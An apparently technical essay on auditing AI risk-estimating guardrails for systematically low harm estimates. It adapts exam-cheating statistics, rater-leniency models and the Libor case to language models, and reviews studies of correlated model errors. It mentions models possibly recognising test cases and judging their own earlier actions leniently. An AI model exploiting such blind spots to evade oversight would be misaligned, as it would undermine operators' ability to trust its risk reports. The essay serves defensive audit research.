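Suppose a predictor estimates the risk of a deletion before and after checking for a backup. The risk is 38% without a backup and 2% with one, and the two cases are equally likely, so the first estimate should be the average, 20%. If the predictor instead starts at 7.7% and moves to 38% or 2% after the check, its estimates rise by 12.3 percentage points on average. About 40 such cases would be enough to detect the bias with 90% power and a false positive rate of 0.001.

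This test works well only if the evidence corrects the bias. If the predictor still reports a third of the correct odds after the check, its later estimates will be 17% and 0.7%. The average estimate then rises only from 7.7% to 8.8%, and the auditor needs about 1,000 cases to detect the rise.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, test a different consequence of the martingale property. They measure how far a probability $\pi$ moves at each step, and how much less uncertain it becomes:

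$$m=(\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t)^2,\qquad r=\pi_t(1-\pi_t)-\pi_{t+1}(1-\pi_{t+1}).$$

For a rational reasoner who starts from the correct probability, $m$ and $r$ are equal on average. In the backup example, the honest predictor's movement is 0.032, and its uncertainty falls by the same amount. The predictor that starts at 7.7% and then corrects itself has an average movement of 0.048, but its uncertainty rises by 0.057, so $m-r$ averages about 0.104.

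The test divides the average of $m-r$ by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. Augenblick and Rabin advise using it only when total movement in the data is at least 3. An honest estimate of 0.5% produces only about 0.005 of movement on average, even if the auditor follows the case until the answer is certain, so a total of 3 would take about 600 such cases.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 human forecasters who updated their predictions about world events. The forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. But excess movement can have other causes, such as overreacting to news, so it does not by itself show that the first estimates were too low.

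For detecting low estimates, the simple average change is often the better test. The difference $m-r$ equals $(1-2\pi_t)(\pi_{t+1}-\pi_t)$, so a rise counts almost fully when the estimate is near zero, not at all at 50%, and negatively above that. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, a reasoner started at 60% when the correct probability was 50%. With 100 cases, a simple test for drift detected the error 52% of the time, and the movement test only 6%. The movement test was much better at detecting overreaction, which it caught 62% of the time, against 3% for the drift test. For small risk estimates the two tests should give similar results, but the drift test is easier to interpret.

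*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applied a related test to language models. A judge model scored how strongly each model believed a claim as it reasoned, and the researchers measured whether the model's starting belief predicted how that belief then changed. In 51 of 54 setups with step-by-step reasoning, higher starting beliefs went with larger upward changes, so the models tended to become more entrenched in their initial views. On forecasting questions, stronger entrenchment went with worse Brier scores.

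This score measures the slope of the changes, not their average, so it would miss the bias in the backup example if every estimate rose by the same amount. The changes also came from the models' own reasoning, without new outside evidence. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies both this score and the movement test to agents that update their beliefs over successive rounds, which is closer to an audit. It also corrects for noise in the measured beliefs, which can look like excess movement.

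An auditor should get a second estimate for every case, or for a random sample. If operators ask for one only when an action starts to look dangerous, the estimates will rise even if the first ones were honest.

### Coherent estimates that are too low

A predictor passes every logical check if its answers come from one coherent assignment of probabilities, however wrong that assignment is. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. These forecasts are absurd, but they don't contradict each other.

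The same is true of a predictor that gives all harms too little probability. Suppose a deletion can destroy a customer's only copy of a file (A), take a service offline (B), do both, or do neither. The biased predictor cuts the odds of at least one harm to a third of their true value, but keeps A alone, B alone, and both in the same proportion to each other.

| | Real probability | Biased estimate |
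|---|---|---|
| Neither harm | 75% | 90% |
| Only A | 15% | 6% |
| Only B | 5% | 2% |
| Both | 5% | 2% |
| A in total | 20% | 8% |
| B in total | 10% | 4% |
| Either harm | 25% | 10% |
| B if A happens | 25% | 25% |

The estimates for A and its negation are 8% and 92%, which sum to 100%. Adding the estimates for A and B and subtracting the overlap gives 8 + 4 − 2 = 10%, which matches the estimate for either harm. Multiplying 8% by the conditional probability of 25% gives 2%, which matches the estimate for both. Yet a guardrail with a 10% threshold on each harm would miss both A and B. More questions about these two events would not help, because any correct calculation from the first four rows will agree with the others. Logical checks cannot detect this bias, and any inconsistency they flag would be a false positive caused by noise.

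Even a predictor that cuts the odds of each event separately comes close to passing. It would give 7.7% for A, 3.6% for B, 1.7% for both and 10% for either. The first three figures imply 9.5% for either, only half a percentage point below the predictor's own answer.

A coherent predictor that underestimates the risk of a harm gives the same low answer when asked about the same event in neutral words, so rewording the question doesn't reveal the error. Comparing the harm with a harmless event that is known to be equally likely can reveal it. For example, an auditor may know that two disks are equally likely to fail, though only one failure would cause harm. A predictor can give the disks different chances of failing without contradicting itself, but the auditor knows that this is wrong.

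The no-drift test can also work, because the evidence comes from the real world rather than from the predictor's assumptions. Suppose a scan gives a warning in 80% of cases where either harm is coming and in 20% of other cases, and the predictor knows these rates. Its estimate of the chance that either harm is coming rises from 10% to 31% after a warning and falls to 2.7% otherwise. If warnings came in 26% of cases, as the predictor's own probabilities imply, its average estimate would stay at 10%. They actually come in 35% of cases, so the average rises to 12.5%. Detecting this drift with 90% power and a false positive rate of 0.001 requires about 480 cases.

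The drift would be smaller if the predictor also dismissed most warnings as false alarms. For an attack that nobody has attempted, there may be no new evidence to cause drift. The comparison with an equally likely harmless event doesn't need new evidence, but for many harms the auditor will not know of such an event.

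## Applying response-pattern tests from examinations

Coherent estimates can still be too low, so an auditor also needs some queries with known answers. The auditor can plant these queries in ordinary traffic and treat them as exam items, marking the predictor's response to each ("harmful" or "safe") right or wrong.

Exam statisticians have long looked for candidates whose answers don't fit their overall score, because cheating, guessing and carelessness can leave odd patterns. Researchers have applied some of these methods to language models, mostly treating the models as exam takers or raters of text. The case for extending the methods to risk estimates is based on argument rather than direct evidence.

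### Item response theory and person fit

Item response theory predicts each answer from the test taker's skill and the properties of the item. In a common version, the probability of a right answer to item $i$ is

$$P_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta-b_i)}}$$

where $\theta$ is skill, $b_i$ is the item's difficulty, and $a_i$ is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong test takers from weak ones. The Rasch model is the simpler case in which all items have the same discrimination. Test designers usually estimate the item properties from many people's answers and then treat them as known. They also assume that, for a given skill, the answers are independent of one another.

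A person-fit statistic measures how well one test taker's answers match these probabilities. One of the most popular is $l_z$. With $X_i$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $w_i=\ln\frac{P_i}{1-P_i}$,

$$l_z=\frac{\sum_i (X_i-P_i)\,w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2\,P_i(1-P_i)}}.$$

Negative values mean the pattern of answers is less likely than usual for someone of that skill. Suppose an auditor plants five harmful cases that a predictor of known skill should detect with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. The table compares two predictors that each catch three of the five.

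| Chance of detection | Weight $w_i$ | Contribution if it catches the three easiest | Contribution if it catches the three hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.94 | +0.15 | −2.80 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | +0.22 | −1.98 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | +0.28 | +0.28 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | −0.85 | +0.25 | −0.59 |
| Total | | +0.90 | −5.09 |
| $l_z$ (total divided by 1.14) | | +0.79 | −4.46 |

The first pattern has a 24% chance of occurring and the second a 0.06% chance. The second figure is so low almost entirely because the predictor missed the two most obvious cases. Lack of skill doesn't explain those misses, since the same predictor caught the two hardest cases to detect.

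Auditors usually compare $l_z$ with a standard normal distribution, but this is unreliable for short tests. The normal distribution gives a value of −4.46 or lower a probability of about 4 in a million, but adding up the probabilities of all the response patterns with values this low gives about 2 in 1,000. Gorney, Sinharay and Eckerly give two reasons the normal distribution is wrong here. The number of items is limited, and the auditor has to estimate the test taker's skill.

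Person-fit statistics also don't show the direction of the error. *Dichotomous mean-square fit statistics*, a help page for the Rasch-model software Winsteps, lists example response patterns with their outfit, which is the average of the squared standardized residuals and should be about 1. Outfit is 3.8 both when a test-taker carelessly misses the easiest item and when a test-taker gets the hardest item right by luck. Infit, a version that gives less weight to very easy and very hard items, is 1.0 in both cases, so it detects neither. An auditor who finds a poor fit therefore has to look at which items caused it to learn the direction of the error.

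### When skill is estimated from the same answers

An auditor rarely knows a predictor's skill in advance, and estimating it from the same answers makes those answers look more normal than they are. The statistician Tom Snijders published a correction in 2001, and Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, derives it more simply. In the Rasch model with a maximum-likelihood estimate of skill, the correction replaces the quantity under the square root with

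$$\sum_i w_i^2P_i(1-P_i)-\frac{\left(\sum_i w_iP_i(1-P_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i P_i(1-P_i)}.$$

The subtracted term is the variation that the skill estimate absorbs. Without the correction, $l_z$ varies less than a standard normal variable even on long tests, so it flags too few cases.

The correction makes little difference in the five-case example. If the auditor estimates skill from the five answers, catching only the hardest three gives −4.14 before the correction and −4.25 after it. The correction matters much more when most of the planted cases are easy, as they may be for a capable predictor. Suppose a long test has equal numbers of cases with detection probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8. The uncorrected $l_z$ then has a standard deviation of only about 0.3, so a test meant to flag 5% of sound predictors would flag almost none of them and would miss many biased ones. If every case were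 equally easy, $l_z$ could not detect anything, because all patterns with the same score would be equally likely.

The correction assumes that the rest of the model is right. *An Iterative Scale Purification Procedure on lz* points out that abnormal answers distort the estimates of skill and difficulty, which makes $l_z$ worse at detecting those answers. *Performance of Person-Fit Statistics Under Model Misspecification* found in simulations that using the wrong item model can greatly increase the false positive rate at some skill levels.

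### Karabatsos's comparison

In 2003, George Karabatsos compared 36 person-fit statistics on simulated exams. Twenty-five used item response theory, and 11 compared each person with the rest of the group. The simulations covered 60 conditions, combining five kinds of abnormal test taker (cheating, creative, guessing, careless and random), four proportions of abnormal test takers (5%, 10%, 25% and 50%) and three test lengths (17, 33 and 65 items).

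$H^T$, a group-based statistic, performed best overall. Linacre (2012) explains in *A Comment on the HT Person Fit Statistic* that it adds up the covariances between one person's answers and everyone else's, then divides by the largest possible total. It runs from −1 to 1, and Karabatsos found that a cutoff of 0.22 worked best for identifying abnormal test takers. Linacre suggests simulating each new dataset to find a suitable cutoff.

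The ranking is disputed. Sinharay (2017) revisited the same simulations in *Are the Nonparametric Person-Fit Statistics More Powerful Than Their Parametric Counterparts?*, and the notes that the testing organization ETS published with the code describe Karabatsos's way of calculating overall accuracy as "inappropriate." No statistic is clearly best on real exam data either. Even among the statistics based on item response theory, $l_z$ is not always the best. In Linacre's comparison in *Lz*, it flagged only one abnormal pattern that infit and outfit both missed.

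A more basic problem for an auditor with a single predictor is that $H^T$ requires other test takers for comparison. The auditor could give the same planted queries to other models, but the result would depend on which models they chose.

### Separating leniency from lack of skill

Person-fit statistics are poor at detecting the simplest form of directional bias, a uniform bias against flagging harm. If every planted query is harmful and the predictor is equally biased against flagging each one, its answers look like those of a less skilled predictor. It still flags obvious cases more often than subtle ones, so the person-fit statistic $l_z$ stays near zero.

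Adding harmless queries solves this problem. Lack of skill makes a predictor miss more harmful cases and wrongly flag more harmless ones. Leniency, a stable tendency to judge cases as milder than they are, causes more misses but fewer wrong flags. A simple model gives the log-odds of a "harmful" verdict as $d/2-\lambda$ for harmful cases and $-d/2-\lambda$ for harmless ones, where $d$ is how well the predictor separates the two and $\lambda$ is its leniency. The table applies these formulas to the error rates Hu measured for three models.

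| Model | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged | Separation $d$ | Leniency $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 54% | 10% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 25% | 6% | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 19% | 10% | 3.6 | 0.4 |

GPT-4.1-mini separates harmful from harmless items slightly better than GPT-5.4-mini, but it needs stronger signs of harm before it flags anything, so it would seem less skilled if tested on harmful items alone. A leniency of zero in this model means only that the two error rates are equal, which may not be what an operator wants. If missing a harm is much worse than blocking a harmless action, a good guardrail should have a negative leniency.

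### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model extends this approach to several raters, several questions about each case, and answers on a scale such as "disagree" to "strongly agree." It models the odds that rater $j$ gives case $n$ the answer $k$ on question $i$ rather than the next milder answer:

$$\ln\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}}=h_n-\beta_i-\lambda_j-\tau_k$$

Here $h_n$ is how harmful the case is, $\beta_i$ is how hard it is to get a high rating on that question, $\lambda_j$ is the rater's leniency, and $\tau_k$ is the extra step needed to reach answer $k$. Many papers call the rater's term severity, but its sign varies, so a high severity can mean a stricter rater in one paper and a more lenient one in another.

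Leniency, $\lambda$, is the closest match in exam statistics to the shift $\delta$. Both move every judgment by the same amount in log-odds, but $\delta$ changes the stated risk, while $\lambda$ changes the chance of a "harmful" verdict. Suppose a guardrail gives a "harmful" verdict when the estimate reaches 10%, and the noise in the estimates, in log-odds, follows a logistic distribution (bell-shaped, with slightly heavier tails than the normal) with a standard deviation of 1. Then $\lambda$ is about $\delta/0.55$. In the file-deletion example, $\delta$ was 1.10, so $\lambda$ is about 2. A predictor without the bias would flag about 81% of deletions with a real risk of 20%, and the biased one would flag about 37%.

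Reducing estimates to verdicts discards information. To detect a shift of 0.3 on these deletions with 90% power and a false positive rate of 0.001, the auditor needs about 340 verdicts but only about 210 of the underlying estimates. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) fits item response models to the probabilities that language models give to answers, as well as to whether the answers were right. It also shows that one ability score can be a poor summary, since a single dimension accounted for about 55% of the variation on computer security questions but only about 26% on abstract algebra.

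The many-facet model can show that one rater is more lenient than another, but not that all of them are too lenient. Adding the same amount to every case's harmfulness and every rater's leniency leaves the predictions unchanged, so the auditor has to fix the scale with something outside the ratings under test, such as cases of known harmfulness. The model also makes strong assumptions about raters. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that it treats all raters as equally consistent, and that even many extended versions assume that a rater's severity doesn't depend on the order of the cases. The second assumption looks doubtful for language models, because Khullar and colleagues found that they often rate an action more leniently when it appears as their own earlier turn.

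### How lenient are language models?

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) is the closest test to a guardrail audit. It fitted the many-facet model to nine language models' hate speech ratings of social media comments, and fixed the scale using ratings from more than 11,000 people. For the main comparison, the language models rated 70 comments on ten questions ranging from negative sentiment to calls for genocide. Each comment already had more than 200 human annotations.

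All nine models flagged hatefulness more readily than the median human, which is the opposite of underestimating harm. But when Sachdeva and Boudol allowed leniency to vary by question, the models were generally more reluctant to give high ratings for dehumanization, violence and genocide than their overall leniency predicted. A single leniency figure can therefore hide differences on the gravest categories, though this comparison is with each model's own average and doesn't show that the models were more lenient than people on these questions. Examples of the largest disagreements suggested that the models read those questions more literally than people did.

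Across 33 models, more capable ones tended to flag less (a correlation of 0.52). Sachdeva and Boudol suggest this could reflect better judgment or changes in training, so greater leniency doesn't necessarily mean worse bias.

Asking about genocide first and sentiment last also made most models less likely to give high ratings, although the effect was statistically significant for only four of the nine. In those four, the odds of moving up to the next more hateful answer fell by a factor of 1.31 to 1.84, a change in leniency of about 0.3 to 0.6. Reordering the questions could therefore create or hide a bias as large as the one an auditor is looking for. Every model was also more likely to flag comments targeting Muslims than its overall leniency predicted, and most were less likely to flag comments targeting gay people.

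Language models can be more lenient than people. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025), a language model was the most lenient scorer of teachers' answers, an older kind of machine-learning model was the strictest, and the human raters were in between. Leniency toward a teacher's answer is different from leniency toward a dangerous action, so we can infer little from either result about how a predictor would estimate risk.

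Other studies apply the same kind of analysis to AI judges. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits separate many-facet models to human and AI ratings of summaries. Each model has its own zero point, so an auditor would need a link, such as shared cases with fixed scores, to compare leniency between the two groups. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, examines both severity and differences between model versions. Leniency may also change between versions, so an operator has reason to repeat a leniency test after each update.

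### Comparing two sets of items

Some exam candidates see questions in advance. Tests for this, called item preknowledge tests, compare a candidate's performance on questions that may have leaked with performance on questions that are known to be secure. The auditor estimates skill separately on the two sets, giving $\hat\theta_1$ and $\hat\theta_2$, and once on all the questions together, giving $\hat\theta$. If $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of the answers, the test statistic is

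$$L=\pm\sqrt{2\left[\ell_1(\hat\theta_1)+\ell_2(\hat\theta_2)-\ell(\hat\theta)\right]}$$

with a plus sign if skill is higher on the suspect set. For a candidate with the same skill on both, $L$ roughly follows a standard normal distribution when both sets are long.

For a predictor, the suspect set could be published safety benchmarks, which may have been in its training data, and the secure set could be newly written cases. Suppose the cases are equally difficult, and the predictor catches 90 of 100 published cases but only 75 of 100 new ones. Then $L$ is 2.83, just short of the 3.09 needed for a false positive rate of 0.001. A predictor with equal skill on both sets would reach 2.83 about 0.2% of the time. With about 250 cases in each set, the test would detect a difference this large about 90% of the time.

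On the same data, $l_z$ would detect nothing, because all the cases are equally difficult. The preknowledge test succeeds because the auditor chooses the two sets and predicts the direction of the difference beforehand. An auditor could run the comparison modeled on the German banks in the same way, with equally difficult cases in the blocking and non-blocking settings.

A large difference could be because the predictor memorized the published cases, because the new cases are harder than the auditor thought, or because the predictor recognized the published cases as a test. Exam boards also use answer-copying indices, but those compare test takers with one another, so they are more useful for checking whether several predictors make the same mistakes.

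### Under-reporting scales

Personality tests have a problem closer to underestimated risk, because people who want a job or custody of a child have a reason to hide their faults. Many tests therefore include an under-reporting scale of statements such as "I have never been angry with anyone." Almost nobody can truthfully agree with many of these, so a high score suggests the person is presenting themselves too favorably.

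These scales work only moderately well. In experiments, volunteers asked to hide their problems typically score around one standard deviation higher than people who answer honestly. If scores are normally distributed and the difference is exactly one standard deviation, a cutoff that wrongly flags 5% of honest people catches only about 26% of those who under-report. If one person in ten under-reports, nearly two-thirds of the people flagged answered honestly. Some of these honest people had unusually strict upbringings and really do avoid common faults.

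An equivalent test for a predictor would consist of questions about ordinary mishaps known to happen fairly often, such as a disk failing within a year or an update breaking a program. A predictor that puts nearly all of these risks close to zero is like a job applicant who claims "I have never been angry." Unlike an applicant, it can answer hundreds of such questions. If the extra questions provided independent information, a scale four times as long would double the separation to two standard deviations, and the same 5% cutoff would catch about 64% of biased predictors.

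This approach has the same weaknesses as the personality scales. A predictor could give low estimates because the operator has excellent backups, so the questions must specify the circumstances. It could also be accurate about disk failures but biased about more serious harms, just as a job applicant might admit to losing their temper but not to stealing.

### How a predictor differs from an exam candidate

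Item response theory can describe language models fairly well when many of them are tested. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, gave 1,100 medical questions to 71 models. They used the answers from 57 of the models to estimate the properties of the questions. For each remaining model, they estimated its skill from its answers to 80% of the questions and then predicted its answers to the rest. The predictions were right 83.3% of the time.

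Luo and colleagues' person-fit statistic flagged unusual patterns among both accurate and inaccurate models, though more often among those with low estimated skill. One of the strongest models, OpenAI's Codex Mini, got 88.5% of the easiest questions right but 98.1% of those in the next difficulty band. The researchers treat reversals like this as a sign that a model may be responding to the format of a question rather than its difficulty. But some of the reversals they list are one percentage point or less and could easily be due to chance.

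An auditor with one predictor doesn't have a population of test takers like this. The auditor can't tell from a single set of answers whether a query was difficult or the predictor was biased on it, so the difficulty estimates have to come from another source. Asking the same predictor again shows how much its answers vary, but it doesn't add a new test taker, because any bias in the model's weights will affect every repetition. Different versions of the model may share the bias too.

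*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) considers two ways to compare one model with human data. The first treats the model's answer probabilities as those of a single imaginary test taker with a given skill level. The second treats them as the spread of answers in a group of people, so a 70% probability means that 70 in 100 people would choose that answer. The two interpretations lead to different tests, so the auditor has to choose an interpretation before deciding what counts as an abnormal answer.

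Using people to set the difficulties is risky, because a case that is obvious to a person may be hard for a model. When Sachdeva and Boudol let the language models' ratings set the scale, the models ranked the comments in much the same order as people did (a correlation of 0.92), but the questions about the most extreme hatred were much further apart. A predictor could therefore get a very low $l_z$ because it missed several cases that are easy only for people.

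Cutoffs set for people may not suit AI models. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compared human and AI-generated answers to questionnaires about computer and mobile-device skills. An infit below 0.70, which indicates answers more regular than the Rasch model predicts, occurred in 37% to 38% of the human records. Among the AI-generated records, it occurred in 43% for computer skills and 53% for mobile devices. An auditor should set the cutoff by testing AI models believed to be free of the bias, but the estimated false positive rate will be unreliable if that belief is wrong.

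Exam boards can also write questions on everything in the syllabus, because somebody knows the answers. For a guardrail, the cases with known answers tend to be harms that people have already studied. A predictor could do well on all of them and still underestimate the risk from a new kind of attack, for which nobody can yet write a planted query with a reliable answer.

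## Testing whether several estimators err low together

If nobody can write a planted query for a new kind of attack, an auditor can ask a second model about it and compare the two risk estimates. This helps only if the second model doesn't make the same mistake, since two models that both put a 20% risk at 8% will agree. The auditor needs to know how often the models err low on the same queries, and how often they would do so if their errors were independent. Exam boards have a similar problem when two candidates share many wrong answers.

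### Answer-copying statistics

Two good students will agree on most questions because they both know the answers. Shared wrong answers are better evidence of copying, especially when each question has several wrong options. *Assessing Unusual Agreement Between the Incorrect Answers of Two Examinees* (Holland, 1996) sets out the theory behind the K-index, which ETS used to judge whether two students' wrong answers match unusually often.

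Suppose a candidate is suspected of copying from another who has 20 wrong answers. Other candidates with as many errors as the suspected copier chose the same wrong option on 25% of those 20 questions, so the suspected copier should match about 5 without copying. Under a binomial distribution, the probability of 12 or more matches is about 0.0009, so 12 matches would justify a flag at a false positive rate of 0.001.

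If the suspect had copied half of the answers at random, this test would detect it about 68% of the time. If the source had made only 8 errors, the test would need at least 7 of them to match, and its power would fall to about 14%. With 4 errors, even a perfect match would not be enough. *The Power of the K-Index (or PMIR) to Detect Copying* (Lewis and Thayer, 1998) concluded that the power to detect substantial copying is "quite low" even when the source has relatively many wrong answers. The same problem would arise with two accurate predictors, because they make few errors to compare.

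The omega index, which James Wollack introduced in 1997, counts all matching answers, right or wrong. An item response model supplies the probability $\pi_i$ that two candidates of given skill independently give the same answer to question $i$. If $M$ is the number of matches,

$$\omega = \frac{M-\sum_i \pi_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i \pi_i(1-\pi_i)}}.$$

The generalised binomial test uses the same count but calculates its exact distribution instead of assuming a normal one. Zopluoglu's software package *CopyDetect* includes all three methods.

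Romero, Riascos and Jara (2014), in *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications*, proved that no test is more powerful than one that flags a high number of matches, whichever questions the suspect copied. The proof assumes that the auditor knows every $\pi_i$, but in practice these probabilities must come from a model of how people answer. To see how much this matters, they paired students who had taken Colombian national exams in different rooms and so could not have copied from each other. At a nominal rate of 1 false flag per 1,000 pairs, versions of omega flagged between 0.23 and 1.61 pairs per 1,000, depending on the version and the exam.

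The most powerful version with an acceptable false positive rate treated one student's answers as fixed and calculated how likely the other student was to match them. This makes sense when one student copies from the other, but a symmetric version seems more natural for two models that did not copy from each other.

Other simulations also favor omega. *Statistical properties of the K-index for detecting answer copying* (Sotaridona and Meijer, 2002) found that omega detected more copying than the K-index in groups of 100 and 500 candidates, while the K-index's false positive rate stayed below the nominal level. *Effects of Test Level Discrimination and Difficulty on Answer-Copying Indices* (Sunbul and Yormaz) found that omega and the generalised binomial test were more powerful on harder exams, where candidates make more errors.

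Applying these indices to guardrails is an extrapolation, and it loses some information. If the only verdicts are "harmful" and "safe," two predictors that miss the same query always give the same wrong verdict, so the only evidence is which queries both miss. Numerical risk estimates are more informative because the auditor can also check whether both are too low by a similar amount.

### Cheating teachers in Chicago

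An outside cause can also lead members of a group to make matching errors. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) looked for teachers and administrators who had changed students' answers or given them the correct ones. Their data included every answer that Chicago students in grades 3 to 7 gave on a standardized test from 1993 to 2000, covering more than 40,000 classroom-years.

They looked for two signs together. One was a large rise in a class's scores followed by a small gain or a fall the next year, since a rise that doesn't come from learning doesn't last. The other was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as an unlikely block of identical answers or a class that missed easy questions but got hard ones right. In one classroom, more than half the students gave the same answers to nine consecutive questions near the end of the test.

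Either sign can occur in an honest classroom, and Jacob and Levitt had no set of classrooms known to be honest. They assumed little cheating among classrooms between the 50th and 75th percentiles on each measure, and used those classrooms to predict how often both signs would occur together by chance. They attributed the excess over that prediction to cheating, which gave an estimate of 3.4% to 5.6% of classrooms a year, depending on the cutoffs. When they assigned students to imaginary classrooms at random, the excess disappeared.

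The researchers measured the method's power by altering real answer sheets. When they corrected three answers for a quarter of a class, the method flagged the class less than 4% of the time. When they corrected six answers for half the class, it flagged the class more than half the time if the answers were consecutive and more than a third of the time if they were scattered. They also simulated honest gains from excellent teaching. The method wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of classes whose gains were as large as those from correcting six answers for half the class, but nearly 40% of classes with the most extreme gains.

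*Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes a stronger check. In spring 2002, the Chicago school system let Jacob and Levitt help choose 117 classrooms for a second test, which specially trained staff gave three to four weeks after the first. These included two control groups, one with large gains but ordinary answer patterns and one chosen at random. Students usually gain about 15 points in a year.

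| Classrooms | Average change in reading score on the second test |
|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | −16.2 |
| Suspicious answers without unusually large gains | −8.8 |
| Anonymous accusations of cheating | −6.8 |
| Large gains but ordinary answers | Slight rise |
| Chosen at random (reading and math combined) | −2.3 |

The control groups make it unlikely that students simply tried less hard the second time. But the method probably missed some cheating, because scores also fell in the four classrooms that people had reported anonymously, none of which would otherwise have qualified as suspicious.

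An auditor could adapt this design to models that may share a source of error, such as the same instructions or misleading document. The auditor would remove the suspected source, then rerun the suspicious queries and a random sample of others. If the estimates rose only on the suspicious queries, that would suggest that the source had lowered them.

### Low submissions to Libor

The Chicago method depends on most classrooms being honest. Comparing members of a group is less useful if nearly all of them err in the same direction. People feared this was happening with Libor, the London Interbank Offered Rate. Every day, each bank on a panel reported the rate at which it could borrow from other banks. The administrator dropped the highest and lowest quarters of the reports and averaged the rest. During the financial crisis, reporting a high rate could make a bank look desperate for cash, so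 each bank had a reason to report a low rate.

Suppose 16 banks can all borrow at about 3.0%. If one of them reports 2.7%, its report is among the four lowest, so the administrator drops it and the average hardly changes. If all 16 report rates 0.3 percentage points too low, Libor falls to about 2.7% and no bank stands out.

An outside reference can reveal a shared error of this kind. In May 2008, the *Wall Street Journal* compared the borrowing costs that banks reported with the price of credit default swaps, which insure investors against a bank's default. Several banks had reported much lower costs than those prices implied, although the newspaper acknowledged that this did not prove they were lying. *Libor Manipulation?* (Abrantes-Metz, Kraten and colleagues, 2012) compared Libor with other short-term interest rates and examined individual banks' reports. Two of the researchers later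 wrote in *Competition Policy International* that their tests, first released in August 2008, had found several unexpected patterns.

After large investigations, Barclays agreed in 2012 to pay about $450 million to American and British authorities and admitted that it had submitted low rates during the crisis to protect its reputation. Traders had also asked for false reports that would make their positions more profitable. Those reports could be too high or too low, so a test for low reports would have covered only part of the misconduct.

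Competition economists call such tests screens. Abrantes-Metz (2013), in *Roundtable on Ex Officio Cartel Investigations and the Use of Screens*, defines a screen as a statistical test built on an economic model and a theory of the suspected wrongdoing. The investigator uses the theory to decide, before seeing the data, which direction of error to look for. *Libor for Detection and Deterrence of Cartel Wrongdoing* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012) argues that any panel bank or competition authority that had run a screen would have found the anomalies and, after investigating, the wrongdoing, though this is easier to claim in hindsight. The article in Competition Policy International is more cautious and notes that screens cannot prove wrongdoing or show intent.

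### Shared errors between language models

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* measured both the directional bias of three language models and how similar their errors were. It concludes that the models are in effect "a single oracle with noise." GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. The average was 0.78 after removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

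Two models' errors can be strongly correlated even if the models have no mistake in common, because each error is the estimate minus the outcome, and both models' estimates are compared with the same outcome. Suppose every event has a real chance of 50%, and two models' estimates vary around 50% with independent noise of 20 percentage points. Both estimates look too low when an event happens and too high when it doesn't, so their errors have a correlation of about 0.86.

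The correlation can also miss a shared bias. Its formula subtracts each model's average error, so it would not change if both models lowered every estimate by ten percentage points. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the better evidence of shared directional bias is that all three models overestimated on average. An auditor should check the average errors as well as the correlation, and measure both against known probabilities where possible.

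Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem with outcomes, because two models can both be wrong without choosing the same answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, and found substantial agreement between models even when both were wrong. Two of Meta's Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both erred, which is easy to explain because one was built on the other. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 did so 99.87% of the time, and the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

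More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) reports a similar trend, using a measure that adjusts for how often two models would agree by chance given their accuracy. Replacing the second model with a more capable one could therefore make the second estimate less independent of the predictor's. The paper also reports that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

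Language models still often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark from October, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the benchmark's questions.

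These results come from legal questions, general benchmarks and world events. They give a reason to expect shared errors in risk estimates, but they don't show how often both estimates will be too low.

### How many shared errors to expect

Suppose an auditor plants 1,000 queries with known risks, and two estimators each err low on 200 of them. If their errors are independent, both should err low on about $1{,}000 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 40$ of the same queries, with a standard deviation of about 5. The auditor finds 120 such queries, about 16 standard deviations more than expected under independence.

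But independence is a poor baseline for language models. If $r$ is the correlation between the two estimators' low errors, counting each query as 1 for a low error and 0 otherwise, the expected number of shared low errors is

$$1{,}000\left[0.2^2 + r(0.2)(0.8)\right] = 40 + 160r.$$

With a correlation of 0.77, this gives about 163, so 120 is no sign of unusual coordination.

However, the 0.77 in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* is a correlation between the sizes of errors, and recording each error only as low or not low discards the sizes. If the sizes follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.77, and the lowest fifth of each estimator's errors count as low, the expected number of shared low errors is about 124. The table shows how the choice of baseline changes the threshold at a false positive rate of 0.001 when each estimator makes 200 low errors.

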